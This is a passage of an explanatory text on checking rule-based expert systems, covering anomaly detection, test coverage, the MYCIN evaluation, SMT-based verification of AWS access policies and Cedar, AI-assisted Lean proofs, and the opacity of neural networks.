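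The chains should also have a limited length, and the rules should not be able to create new names or numbers indefinitely. A limit on the number of firings guarantees that every run ends. But if the engine reaches the limit before finishing, it must report this, and the checker must treat the report as a possible output.

The result should not depend on the order in which the rules fire. If 12 rules can all fire at the same point, there are 479,001,600 possible orders. A checker can ignore the order if the reasoning is monotonic. In other systems, the rule writers can specify the order where it matters, and the checker then has to use the same order as the engine.

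Dividing a rule base into modules can reduce the work even more. Suppose 60 yes-or-no inputs fall into six groups of ten, and each group has its own module that passes a single yes-or-no result to a final module. A checker can try all 1,024 input combinations for each of the six modules and then all 64 combinations of their results, for a total of 6,208 cases instead of 2⁶⁰. This works only if the final module uses nothing except those six results.

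The US Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) explains how to divide a rule base in this way and prove properties of the parts. As a trial, a team applied the handbook's procedures to PAMEX, a road maintenance planning system with 327 rules and 20 input variables. They worked mainly with pen and paper and found programming errors that the developers and users had not noticed.

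Grouping rules by the item they give values for does not always divide a rule base into much smaller parts. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 percent of the rules gave values for the same item, so nearly all the rules in each would have ended up in one group.

Finally, someone has to write down the property to check. COVER and KB-Reducer both let users state which facts cannot occur together, such as being male and pregnant. Specialists in the field have to supply this information, and Preece and colleagues note that these specialists often discover what is missing only after a first check has produced impossible cases. In the benefits office, a student who receives both "eligible" and "refused" does not violate any property unless someone has stated that the two decisions conflict.

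## Which faults can be found without proving the whole system correct?

A program can find some faults in a rule base without being given the right answer to any case. It searches for *anomalies*, which are patterns in the rules that suggest a fault, such as two rules that contradict each other. Engineers can find other faults by running the system on test cases or by asking specialists to judge its answers.

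### Suspicious patterns in the rules

Preece and colleagues define the main anomalies by what a rule base can conclude from permitted inputs. In everyday terms:

- A rule is *redundant* if removing it never changes the final conclusions. Suppose a university's rules state that professors have doctorates, that people with doctorates have bachelor's degrees, and that people with bachelor's degrees are graduates. A fourth rule, that professors are graduates, adds nothing.
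- A rule is *subsumed* if another rule reaches the same conclusion with fewer conditions. In the benefits office, R1 would subsume the rule "if the person has a low income and a dependent child, add 'eligible'".
- Rules are *conflicting* if some permitted input leads them to conclusions that cannot both hold.
- Rules are *circular* if their conclusions depend on each other in a loop, as in "people with degrees are graduates" and "graduates have degrees".
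- A rule is *unreachable* if no permitted input can make it fire. A related anomaly is a conclusion that nothing uses, often because of a typing error such as "profesor".
- A rule is *missing* if some permitted input leads to no final conclusion. For example, a rule base might give a cost for small and large items but not for medium ones.

Checking the eight kinds of applicant to the benefits office reveals two of these anomalies, even when R3 always fires first. Three kinds get no decision, which suggests missing rules. A childless student with a low income gets both decisions, so R1 and R2 conflict.

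An anomaly is not always a fault. The developers may have added the fourth rule about professors as a shortcut, but anyone who later changes the other three rules will have to remember to change the shortcut too.

### Checking a table of drug doses

The Rule Checker Program, written for the cancer treatment adviser ONCOCIN, finds several of these anomalies. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe it in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. The program first groups the rules that set the same item in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it lists every item the rules use as a condition and builds a table with a row for each combination of values. It then looks for rows that no rule covers and rows that several rules cover.

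Their example is the dose of the drug cytoxan. A developer has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether this caused any errors. The rules have three conditions, so the table has eight rows:

| Do blood counts allow a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since major radiation? | Rules that apply | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 (76 as default) | none |
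| no | yes | yes | 67 and 667 | redundant |
| yes | yes | no | 76 as default | none |
| no | yes | no | none | missing |
| yes | no | yes | 82 (76 as default) | none |
| no | no | yes | 69 and 600 | conflicting |
| yes | no | no | 76 as default | none |
| no | no | no | none | missing |

Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN uses only if the ordinary rules fail, so it does not conflict with Rules 80 and 82. The conflict between Rules 69 and 600 is more serious. Both apply to patients whose blood counts require a lower dose, but only Rule 69 reduces it. ONCOCIN stops as soon as one rule has set the dose, so the patient's dose would depend on which rule it tried first.

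Rules 67 and 667 give the same dose, which does no harm until someone changes one of them and forgets the other. Suwa and colleagues point out that redundant rules can do harm immediately in a system with certainty factors, because the system counts the same evidence twice.

For each missing rule, the checker writes out the conditions and leaves the dose blank for a specialist to fill in. Suwa and colleagues ran it regularly while building ONCOCIN, and it suggested rules their cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicting and redundant rules it found appeared because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a combination of values that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realized that several yes-or-no items were really different values of a single item.

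But the checker cannot detect a wrong dose. Rule 80 gives 250 milligrams per square meter of body surface. If someone had typed 520 instead, the table would have had the same gaps and conflicts, and the row for Rule 80 would still have looked correct.

Businesses still write decision tables of this kind, often in a standard called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Each DMN table has a *hit policy*, which determines what happens when a case matches several rows. Under the "unique" policy, no case may match more than one row, so every overlap is an error. Under "any", rows may overlap if they give the same result. Under "first", the software uses the first matching row, so overlaps are allowed but the order of the rows matters.

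A checker must therefore account for the hit policy. Suppose the benefits office has one row that makes people with low incomes eligible and another that refuses childless students. Under "unique", a checker should report the overlap for childless students with low incomes. Under "first", the office would accept or refuse these students depending on which row came first, and a check for overlaps alone could not show which order the office intended. The checker could still look for rows that can never apply because earlier rows cover all their cases.

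DMN tables often contain ranges of numbers, which make small gaps easy to overlook. If one row applies to people under 18 and another to people over 18, nobody who is exactly 18 gets a decision. A checker can find this gap by sorting the boundaries and testing each boundary value and each interval between them. With two numerical inputs, such as age and income, each row covers a rectangle on a chart, and the checker looks for rectangles that overlap and areas that no rectangle covers. A table that passes these checks may still use the wrong age limit.

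### Comparing rules in pairs and along chains

Lockheed's CHECK program works on a whole rule base instead of one table at a time. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, designed it to find programming errors before testing begins. According to Preece and colleagues, it compares every pair of rules and stores the results in three tables:

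- The "if-if" table records whether two rules have the same conditions, different conditions, or conditions that contradict each other, or whether one rule has all the other's conditions and more.
- The "then-then" table compares their conclusions in the same way.
- The "then-if" table records whether one rule's conclusion is a condition of the other.

Suppose one rule classifies all students as undergraduates and another classifies students without a bachelor's degree as undergraduates. The "then-then" table shows that the rules have the same conclusion, and the "if-if" table shows that the second has an extra condition. CHECK therefore reports the second rule as subsumed. It finds circular rules by looking for loops in the "then-if" table. For example, one rule might conclude that enrolled members of the university are students, and another that students are enrolled.

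The later paper *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* adds a check for unnecessary conditions. If one rule refers low-income students to an adviser and another refers low-income non-students to the same adviser, neither rule needs to mention whether the person is a student.

Comparing rules in pairs misses anomalies that involve longer chains. It misses the redundant rule about professors, for example, because it takes all three of the other rules to show that professors are graduates. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, criticizes the checkers of the time for a similar weakness. They could find two rules with similar conditions and directly opposite conclusions, but not rules whose conclusions lead to a contradiction only after further reasoning. Lydiard thought the second kind of conflict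 was probably much more common, and more troublesome.

Preece and colleagues compared the ONCOCIN checker and CHECK with KB-Reducer, COVER and Lockheed's EVA, three later tools that can follow chains of rules. To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions are true, and tries to derive its conclusion from the remaining rules. To look for a conflict, EVA works backward from facts that someone has declared incompatible to find inputs that would lead to all of them.

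| Tool | Redundant rules | Conflicting rules | Circular rules | Missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN checker | pairs | pairs | no | within one table |
| CHECK | pairs | pairs | yes | only unused values of an item |
| KB-Reducer | along chains | along chains | yes | no |
| EVA | along chains | along chains | yes | only unused values of an item |
| COVER | along chains | along chains | yes | along chains, for likely combinations |

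The table shows what each tool is designed to find, not how well it works in practice. Nguyen and colleagues report that they used CHECK on many kinds of knowledge bases, but Preece and colleagues found no examples from real knowledge bases in the papers about it. The papers on EVA contained only toy examples. KB-Reducer cannot check for redundant or conflicting rules until someone has removed any circular ones.

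### Faults in finished systems

The evidence for COVER is better. Preece and Shinghal ran it on five systems that the developers had already tested to their satisfaction and delivered to users, and it still found errors. In NASA's backpack program, for example, one rule could never fire because a condition contained "off" instead of "on".

Another of the five was DISPLAN, which helped the UK health service plan patients' care. For homeless patients, one of its rules set the item "going home" to "no", and another set every item in the home assessment to "irrelevant". "Going home" was part of that assessment, so it received two values. The conflict was hard to see from the text of the rules because the second rule did not name the item. DISPLAN also had a redundant rule about patients' mental state, because its developers had introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment without fully updating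 the older rules.

Other anomalies were harmless. A system that diagnosed telephone equipment for Bell Canada had one rule for when four warning lamps were lit and another for when three of those four were lit. COVER reported that the second rule subsumed the first. But the developers had put the more specific rule first, and the engine always tried rules in order, so the system worked as they intended. COVER also reported a missing rule for a case in which a fuse had not blown but the user had answered a question about replacing it. The system did not need this rule, because nobody needs to replace a fuse that has not blown.

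Preece and Shinghal concluded that three types of anomaly were least likely to be errors: subsumed rules, deliberate loops, and missing rules for cases where the system should do nothing. Preece wrote in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the simplest checks found the highest percentage of faults. These checks look for conditions that nothing can satisfy and for inputs and conclusions that nothing uses. They are also the quickest, so developers can run them after every few edits.

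Preece reports that Boeing analyzed seven of its own systems with a later version of KB-Reducer and found various faults. But he notes that checkers like these use only the rules and no information about the real world. If someone swapped the words "eligible" and "refused" throughout the benefits office's rules, a checker would find the same anomalies as before, even though the office would now refuse people because they had low incomes.

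### Tests that make every rule fire

Testing can reveal such mistakes if someone knows what the answers should be. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared testing with a simple checker by planting faults in a 41-rule system for semiconductor manufacturing. The checker, which compared rules only in pairs, performed poorly, while manual testing was highly effective. But Preece points out in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry.

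In larger systems, test results depend on which cases the testers choose. Barr (1999) warns in *Applications of rule-base coverage measures to expert system evaluation* that a high score on test cases applies only to the parts of the rule base that those cases used. Testers can therefore measure *coverage*, the extent to which their cases have used the rules and the connections between them.

Three tests are enough to fire all three rules in the benefits office. A person with only a low income fires R1 and is eligible. A childless student whose income is not low fires R2 and is refused. A person with a low income and a child, who is not a student, fires R1 and R3 and is eligible. All three decisions look reasonable, but none of the tests involves a childless student with a low income, who would be both eligible and refused, or any applicant who would get no decision.

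*Path coverage* is more demanding because it requires testing every combination of rules that can lead to a conclusion. Suppose a diagnosis needs three intermediate facts, and any of four rules can establish each fact. The diagnosis then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths, although four well-chosen tests could fire all twelve rules. Those four tests might miss a fault that occurs only when two particular rules fire together.

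Barr considers full path coverage unrealistic for most systems and proposes five less demanding measures. The weakest requires at least one test for each final conclusion. The strongest requires the tests to use every connection between a condition and a conclusion at least once, but not in every combination. Barr's tool, TRUBAC, shows which connections the tests have not used and can help testers construct an input that would use them. If a specialist reviews that input and thinks no such case could occur, the rules behind it may be wrong.

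High coverage can be a warning sign that rules are missing. Suppose every rule has fired, but the testers know that their cases include no veterans. By Barr's reasoning, the rule base probably has no rules for veterans. Coverage measures only the use of existing rules, so it cannot directly show which rules are missing.

Barr also used coverage to find unnecessary rules in a 76-rule prototype for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. Barr removed 5 rules after checking the rules' structure, and another 20 based on the coverage results. The second step assumed that the test cases represented every type of patient the system would be used to diagnose. If they did not, some of the 20 rules may have been for rare diseases missing from the test cases.

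### Comparing related cases

Testers often do not know the right answers. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) summarizes surveys in which 52 percent of systems had no documented requirements. Specialists can supply the right answers, but this is expensive and they often disagree.

*Metamorphic testing* avoids part of this problem by comparing the system's answers for related inputs. The tester needs to know how the answers should be related, but not what the correct answers are. For example, someone testing tax software may not know how much a family owes. But if the family gets another deduction and nothing else changes, its tax should not go up. If it does, at least one of the two results is wrong.

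The order in which a clerk at the benefits office types the facts should not affect the decision. To check this, a tester could enter the same case twice, such as a student with a low income and a child, typing the facts in a different order each time. If the engine prefers the newest fact, the two decisions can differ, and the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing benefits law. Rushby's suggestion of running the same case under different methods of conflict resolution works the same way.

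This method misses errors that affect both answers equally. If a program overstates every family's tax by 100 dollars, the tax will still go down when a family gains a deduction. The expected relation can also be wrong. A tester might assume that a small pay raise should never make anyone lose a benefit, but some laws set a strict income limit. A program that applies such a law correctly could then fail the test. So someone who knows the subject still needs to choose the relations.

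### Asking specialists to judge the answers

Specialists can review an expert system by reading its rules or by judging its answers. In the surveys that Tsai and colleagues summarize, a specialist had checked the knowledge base of 59 percent of the systems. Reading the rules can reveal a wrong dose that a checker would miss, but the reader must still work out what the rules do together, which is hard. Judging answers avoids this problem, but specialists may be biased if they know the answers came from a computer.

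*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a 1979 study that dealt with this bias. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three could be viral.

MYCIN received a summary of each case and recommended drugs. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student did the same. Including the treatment the patient actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendations and rated the ten prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one came from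 a computer program.

Each judge rated a prescription as equivalent to their own, as an acceptable alternative or as unacceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
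| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

In the second column of results, "most" means at least five of the eight judges.

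The judges also rejected many of the specialists' prescriptions, so MYCIN's score of 65 percent is not the failure it might have seemed on its own. MYCIN got the most acceptable ratings, but its lead of two over the best faculty member is too small to show that it was better. The study is stronger evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on these cases.

Some of MYCIN's low ratings came from disagreements among the judges. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges recommended penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. In another case, most of the judges agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rejected it.

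Ten cases can test only a small part of a rule base and can easily miss a faulty rule that affects few patients. Yu and colleagues chose varied and difficult cases partly to make better use of a small sample, and they report that the team also tested MYCIN on several hundred others. But the judges saw only the prescriptions, so they could not have noticed a faulty rule that did not change the recommended drugs.

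Judges can also share a mistaken belief with the specialists who supplied the rules. The last column of the table depends less on opinion, because it compares the drugs with the organism that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN's drugs covered the organism in every case that needed drugs, but so did the treatment the patients had received. The hospital's doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

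## How can a property be proved for every possible input?

To prove that a property holds for every input, an engineer can have a computer search for one input that breaks it. The engineer writes the rules as a logical formula, adds a statement that the property fails, and gives both to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values the solver finds describe an input that breaks the property. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every input.

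### The benefits office as a formula

Suppose the property is that nobody is both eligible and refused. If the engine always fires R3 first, an engineer can write the three rules as lines 1 to 3 below and the opposite of the property as line 4:

1. "Exempt" is in memory exactly when the person has a dependent child.
2. "Refused" is in memory exactly when the person is a student and "exempt" is not in memory.
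3. "Eligible" is in memory exactly when the person has a low income.
4. "Eligible" and "refused" are both in memory.

Given line 4, line 3 means the person has a low income, and line 2 means the person is a student who is not exempt. By line 1, the person has no dependent child. All four lines are therefore true of a low-income student without a dependent child, so the property fails. The solver can find this applicant without checking the other seven kinds of applicant.

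Line 3 needs the words "exactly when" because R1 means only that a low income leads to "eligible". If line 3 meant no more than that, the solver could make "eligible" true for someone with a high income and report a case that could never happen. "Exactly when" adds that no other rule writes "eligible", so the engineer has to update the line if someone adds a rule that does.

One way to repair the rules is to add the condition "not a student, or exempt" to R1. Line 3 then becomes: "eligible" is in memory exactly when the person has a low income and is either not a student or exempt. The search for a counterexample now fails:

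1. A counterexample needs both "eligible" and "refused".
2. "Refused" requires the person to be a student and not exempt.
3. "Eligible" requires the person to be either not a student or exempt.
4. The person is a student, so the first option in step 3 is impossible.
5. The person is not exempt, so the second option is impossible too.
6. No input can therefore produce both decisions.

This argument doesn't depend on who is exempt or why. If the office added 57 more yes-or-no facts and hundreds of exemption rules, the same six steps would still cover all 2⁶⁰ inputs, as long as the engine finished applying the exemption rules before it tried R1 and R2.

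### How a solver avoids trying every input

A SAT solver handles formulas made of yes-or-no facts. It first works out which values the formula forces, as in the steps above. When no more values are forced, it guesses a value for one fact and works out what follows. If its guesses lead to a contradiction, it identifies the ones responsible and adds a line to the formula to forbid that combination.

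Suppose there are 60 true-or-false facts, and the solver finds that an applicant cannot be a veteran, a homeowner and under 18 all at once. It adds a line to the formula that rules out every input with that combination. The solver then never has to try those inputs, which are an eighth of the total, or about 144 quadrillion. Some formulas still take exponential time, but the search can be quick when most contradictions involve only a few facts.

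SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend this method to numbers, text and other kinds of data. Suppose a counterexample would need an income above 20,000, a rent of more than half the income, and a rent below 8,000. The SAT part of the solver treats these as three separate true-or-false conditions and may try to make them all true. A second part, which handles arithmetic, finds that the first two require a rent above 10,000, which contradicts the third. The SAT part then excludes that combination and continues searching. The solver can therefore handle rules that compare income with rent, which a checker cannot do by dividing income and rent into ranges separately.

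### An early version for expert systems

Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, applied logical proof to expert systems long before these solvers were in wide use. They wrote a system's rules as axioms and added axioms about the subject and how the rule language works. They then stated each checking task as a conjecture to be proved, such as that every run ends or that a certain situation can never arise.

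Waldinger and Stickel's axioms cover the rule language as well as the rules, so their method can handle some difficulties that simpler checkers cannot. In the 1991 version of their paper, they report that the method also works for rules that delete facts from working memory.

Many expert systems have no written specification, so Waldinger and Stickel also proposed that an engineer could try to prove a series of conjectures and build up a specification from the results. At the benefits office, the first conjecture might be that nobody is both eligible and refused. When the proof failed, the engineer would have to find out which decision a childless student with a low income should get, and would add the answer to the specification. They suggest that engineers could eventually use such a specification to rebuild the system as conventional software.

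### Access policies at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses solvers to check rules on a very large scale. Its customers write policies that determine who can use their files and other resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, the tool AWS built to analyze these policies.

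An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain actions by certain users, sometimes only if a condition is met, such as the request coming from a particular network. AWS grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. The order of the statements doesn't matter, and no statement adds a fact for another to use. This makes policies much simpler than most expert systems, but a long policy can still have effects its author did not expect.

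Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course with two possible policies:

- Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers.
- Policy Y lets everyone read all the course files, except that students cannot read the answers.

Someone who tested only requests from students and assistants for the exam and the answers would find no difference between policies X and Y. Zelkova compares the policies fully by searching for a request that one allows and the other does not. Y allows everything that X allows, plus many requests that X forbids, such as a request from anyone on the internet to read the class roster.

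Customers can use the same comparison to check a property by writing the property as a policy. For example, the university might want to let people read course files only from its own network. An administrator would write a policy that allows reading only from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. If the real policy allows nothing that this policy forbids, the property holds.

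Zelkova also has built-in checks for common mistakes. In one example, two policies both appear to accept messages from only one source. The second puts the prefix "ForAllValues" before the condition, which makes the condition true whenever a request doesn't include a source. Anyone can therefore send a message by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly classifies only the second policy as open to the world.

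Text patterns in the policies make the worst case at least as hard as checking an acyclic rule base. But Zelkova answered 99 percent of a random sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers on each question at once and uses the first answer. AWS built one of these solvers for complicated text patterns. It was the fastest in only 525 of a million checks that had a counterexample, but in many of those the other solvers would never have finished. If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown".

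In 2018, AWS services used Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, a single solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products. *Visiting Armin Biere and Robert Jones* (2026), a visit report by the university research group SAtRes, gives the same daily figure for access to Amazon's file storage. Use has clearly grown a lot, but these figures count calls to solvers, and one question to Zelkova can lead to several.

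The growth came partly because customers no longer had to write properties. Access Analyzer, one of the services built on Zelkova, lists who outside a customer's account can use the customer's resources, and the customer decides whether each case is intended. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reports that millions of customers use services of this kind.

At this scale, even rare timeouts matter. Amazon's file storage has a feature that blocks public access. If the check behind it times out, the feature treats the files as public and blocks access to them. This protects confidential files, but it can also lock out people who should have access. In Amazon's tests, a newer version of a solver answered some questions that the old one could not, but timed out on others that the old one had answered. Amazon therefore kept the old version alongside the new one.

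### What Cedar leaves out

AWS designed Zelkova for an existing policy language. When its engineers designed a newer language, Cedar, they made ease of checking a design goal. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation from Cedar policies to SMT formulas. The translation is *sound*, meaning that if the formula has no solution, there is no counterexample. It is *complete*, meaning that every counterexample the solver finds is real. It is also *decidable*, meaning that a method exists that always reaches an answer.

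To achieve this, the designers left out or restricted several features that are common in other languages:

- Cedar has no general loops, so a policy cannot go through a list and add up the incomes of everyone in a household.
- Policies cannot change any data, so one policy cannot add a fact that another then uses.
- Policies can check whether something belongs to a set or group, but they cannot run general searches, such as asking whether any member of a team is under 18.
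- Policies can compare text with simple patterns, but they cannot do more complicated text processing.
- Policies can multiply a number by a constant, but not by another unknown number.

The benefits office would therefore have to write its rules differently. Cedar does not allow R3 to add "exempt" for R2 to use, so an author would have to write the dependent-child condition directly into the policy on refusals. If a decision depended on total household income, the office's other software would have to calculate the total and supply it as an input. A proof about the Cedar policies would not cover that calculation.

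The translation also has to handle groups inside other groups. Suppose a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow such a circle, so the policy can never apply. But unless the translation rules out the circle, a solver could assume it exists and report a false counterexample. A Cedar policy can refer to only a limited number of teams and other items, so the translator adds the statements needed to rule out circles among those. It does not add a statement about every possible team, because that would make the problem undecidable and solvers may then time out. Cutler and colleagues proved that the limited set of statements is enough.

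Developers can use the translation to check that an edit has not changed what a set of policies does. In a to-do list application, for example, one policy lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A developer combines the two into a single policy but accidentally also stops interns from seeing their own lists. The solver finds a request by an intern named Aaron to see his lists, which the old policies allow and the new one does not.

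No program can make this kind of comparison in every case for Datalog. Cutler and colleagues cite this as an obstacle to a similar checker for Rego, a Datalog-based language that many companies use for access policies. In tests of their own checker on three sample applications, translating and solving took an average of 75.1 milliseconds. Each application had only a few policies, so the tests are weak evidence about how long the check would take for thousands.

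Amazon now also uses automated reasoning to limit what AI agents can do. Amazon Science describes a service in which a team states in ordinary language which tools and data an agent may use, and the system checks the resulting policies in milliseconds.

### What a proof assumes

A solver's proof is about a formula. It applies to the real system only if the formula represents the rules correctly, the engine runs the rules as the formula describes, and the property proved is the one people need.

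Translation errors can be subtle. Backes and colleagues discuss the text pattern "ab\*bc", in which the star stands for any characters, including none. The natural-seeming translation, "starts with 'ab' and ends with 'bc'", wrongly accepts "abc", which meets both conditions by using the same "b" twice. Zelkova therefore has to exclude "abc" separately.

Circular rules can also let a solver accept facts that the rule engine would not conclude. If an engineer translates "graduates have degrees" and "people with degrees are graduates" as "someone is a graduate exactly when they have a degree", the solver can treat a person who never went to university as a graduate with a degree, because each fact justifies the other.

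The formula also has to represent errors that occur during evaluation. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error while it evaluates a request. If a policy that forbids a request fails in this way, another policy may allow that request.

The proof for the repaired benefits office is correct at every step, but it assumes that R3 always fires before R2, so it does not apply to an engine that fires R2 first. In that engine, a student with a low income and a child still gets both decisions, because "exempt" is added too late to stop the refusal but satisfies the new condition in R1.

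Cedar's developers dealt with this risk by writing a second version of the engine in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. They proved several properties of this version, such as that a request is never allowed if any policy forbids it. They then ran both this version and the engine that customers use on large numbers of random inputs and compared the results. Cutler and colleagues report finding nearly two dozen bugs through random tests of the engine, and others while writing the proofs.

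Amazon has since done something similar for all of AWS, replacing the engine that decides on every request with one it had proved correct, according to Amazon Science. AWS says it handles more than 1.2 billion of these requests per second. Amazon also compared the new engine's decisions with quadrillions of real ones. This could reveal a mistake in the specification, which a proof that the engine follows the specification would miss.

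The solver can be wrong too. An engineer can confirm a reported counterexample by running the rules on that input, but has no input to run if the solver reports that no counterexample exists. Winterer and Su (2024) call cvc5 and Z3, the two most powerful SMT solvers, very reliable, but note that the solvers' developers have fixed hundreds of correctness and performance bugs. The paper gives an example of a critical bug in cvc5 that could make its answers wrong.

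As a safeguard, a solver can write out its reasoning for a separate program to check. *Extending DRAT to SMT* describes a version of cvc5 that does this. Part of the checker is itself proved correct in Lean, so people have less code to trust. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues similarly use Lean to check the results of fast Datalog engines.

Choosing the right property can be the hardest part. To check that private files are not public, a solver needs an exact definition of "public". Amazon's definition looks at which accounts, networks and users a policy trusts, and treats any access beyond a limited group as public. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the definition includes a limit on how many internet addresses a policy may allow. An office network can have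 256 addresses, so allowing that many is normally harmless. But a policy that lists two ranges, each covering half of all IPv4 addresses, is open to everyone who uses IPv4. The limit has to lie between these cases, and logic alone cannot determine where.

The benefits office has the same problem. The repaired rules refuse a childless student with a low income. The office could instead have changed R2 so that it never refuses anyone with a low income, which would make this student eligible. Either repair guarantees that nobody gets both decisions, so the proof cannot show which repair the law requires. The property also allows applicants to get no decision, and three kinds of applicant still get none after the repair to R1.

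### Proofs written by AI

An SMT solver can often check a particular set of policies automatically, but proving that an engine works for every set of policies usually requires a proof assistant such as Lean. Experts used to write most of these proofs by hand, which took a lot of time, but AI systems can now do much of this work.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and fills roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version in Lean. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published arguments. One was serious enough that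 the Lean proof had to take a different route at that point, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

Lean checks every step of the 43.1 million lines, so nobody has to read them to trust the reasoning, but someone still has to read the statement they prove. This can be difficult. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement of the classification, and an AI system wrote those too. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

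Xena also gives an example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. In Lean, the usual symbol for these numbers includes zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI system that tried to prove this version would fail, and someone would probably notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch, because the proof succeeds. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who only saw that Lean had accepted the code could have assumed so.

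Lean can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected the soundness of Lean's checking. A bug in an SMT solver poses a similar risk. A second, independent checker can reduce this risk.

Amazon Science reports that Amazon now uses language models with proof assistants to find proofs for more systems, including much larger ones. The same approach could make it practical to prove that an inference engine follows its specification, or that a rule base satisfies hundreds of properties instead of a few. But the specification for a real benefits system might include thousands of lines defining terms such as "income" and "dependent child", and specialists in benefits law would still have to check those definitions against the law.

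## Is a neural network opaque and checkable in the same way?

Rule bases and neural networks are both hard to predict, but for slightly different reasons. The benefits office's rules use named concepts, such as "student" and "refused", and the hard part is working out how the rules interact. A network's interactions are at least as hard to follow, and its weights are not labeled with concepts. A language model's file contains billions of numbers such as 0.0173.

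People can read the weights of a very small network if someone has labeled its inputs and output. Suppose a network has one input that is 1 for students and another that is 1 for people with a dependent child, and each is otherwise 0. Its only unit multiplies the student input by 1 and the child input by −1, then adds the results. It outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The output is 1 for students without a dependent child and 0 for everyone else, which matches the office's refusals when R3 fires before R2. In a large network, most units take their inputs from other units and pass their results to others, and nobody has labeled those units.

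### Working through a language model by hand

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a *dense* model uses nearly all its *parameters*, which are its weights and a few other stored numbers. It multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, so a model with one billion parameters needs about two billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need about 63 years to produce a single token.

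One billion parameters is small for a language model. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion, and a person would need about 2,000 years to compute each token. By comparison, the clerk who reread all 772 of XCON's rules before each firing needed a little over a year of working time for a whole computer order. Even someone who made only one mistake per million operations would make about 2,000 mistakes per token on the one-billion-parameter model, and many volunteers in the experiments described earlier made mistakes on networks that took only minutes to compute.

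Even after finishing the calculation, the person would not know why the model produced that token. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic acknowledge in *decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that they understand the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behavior they see.

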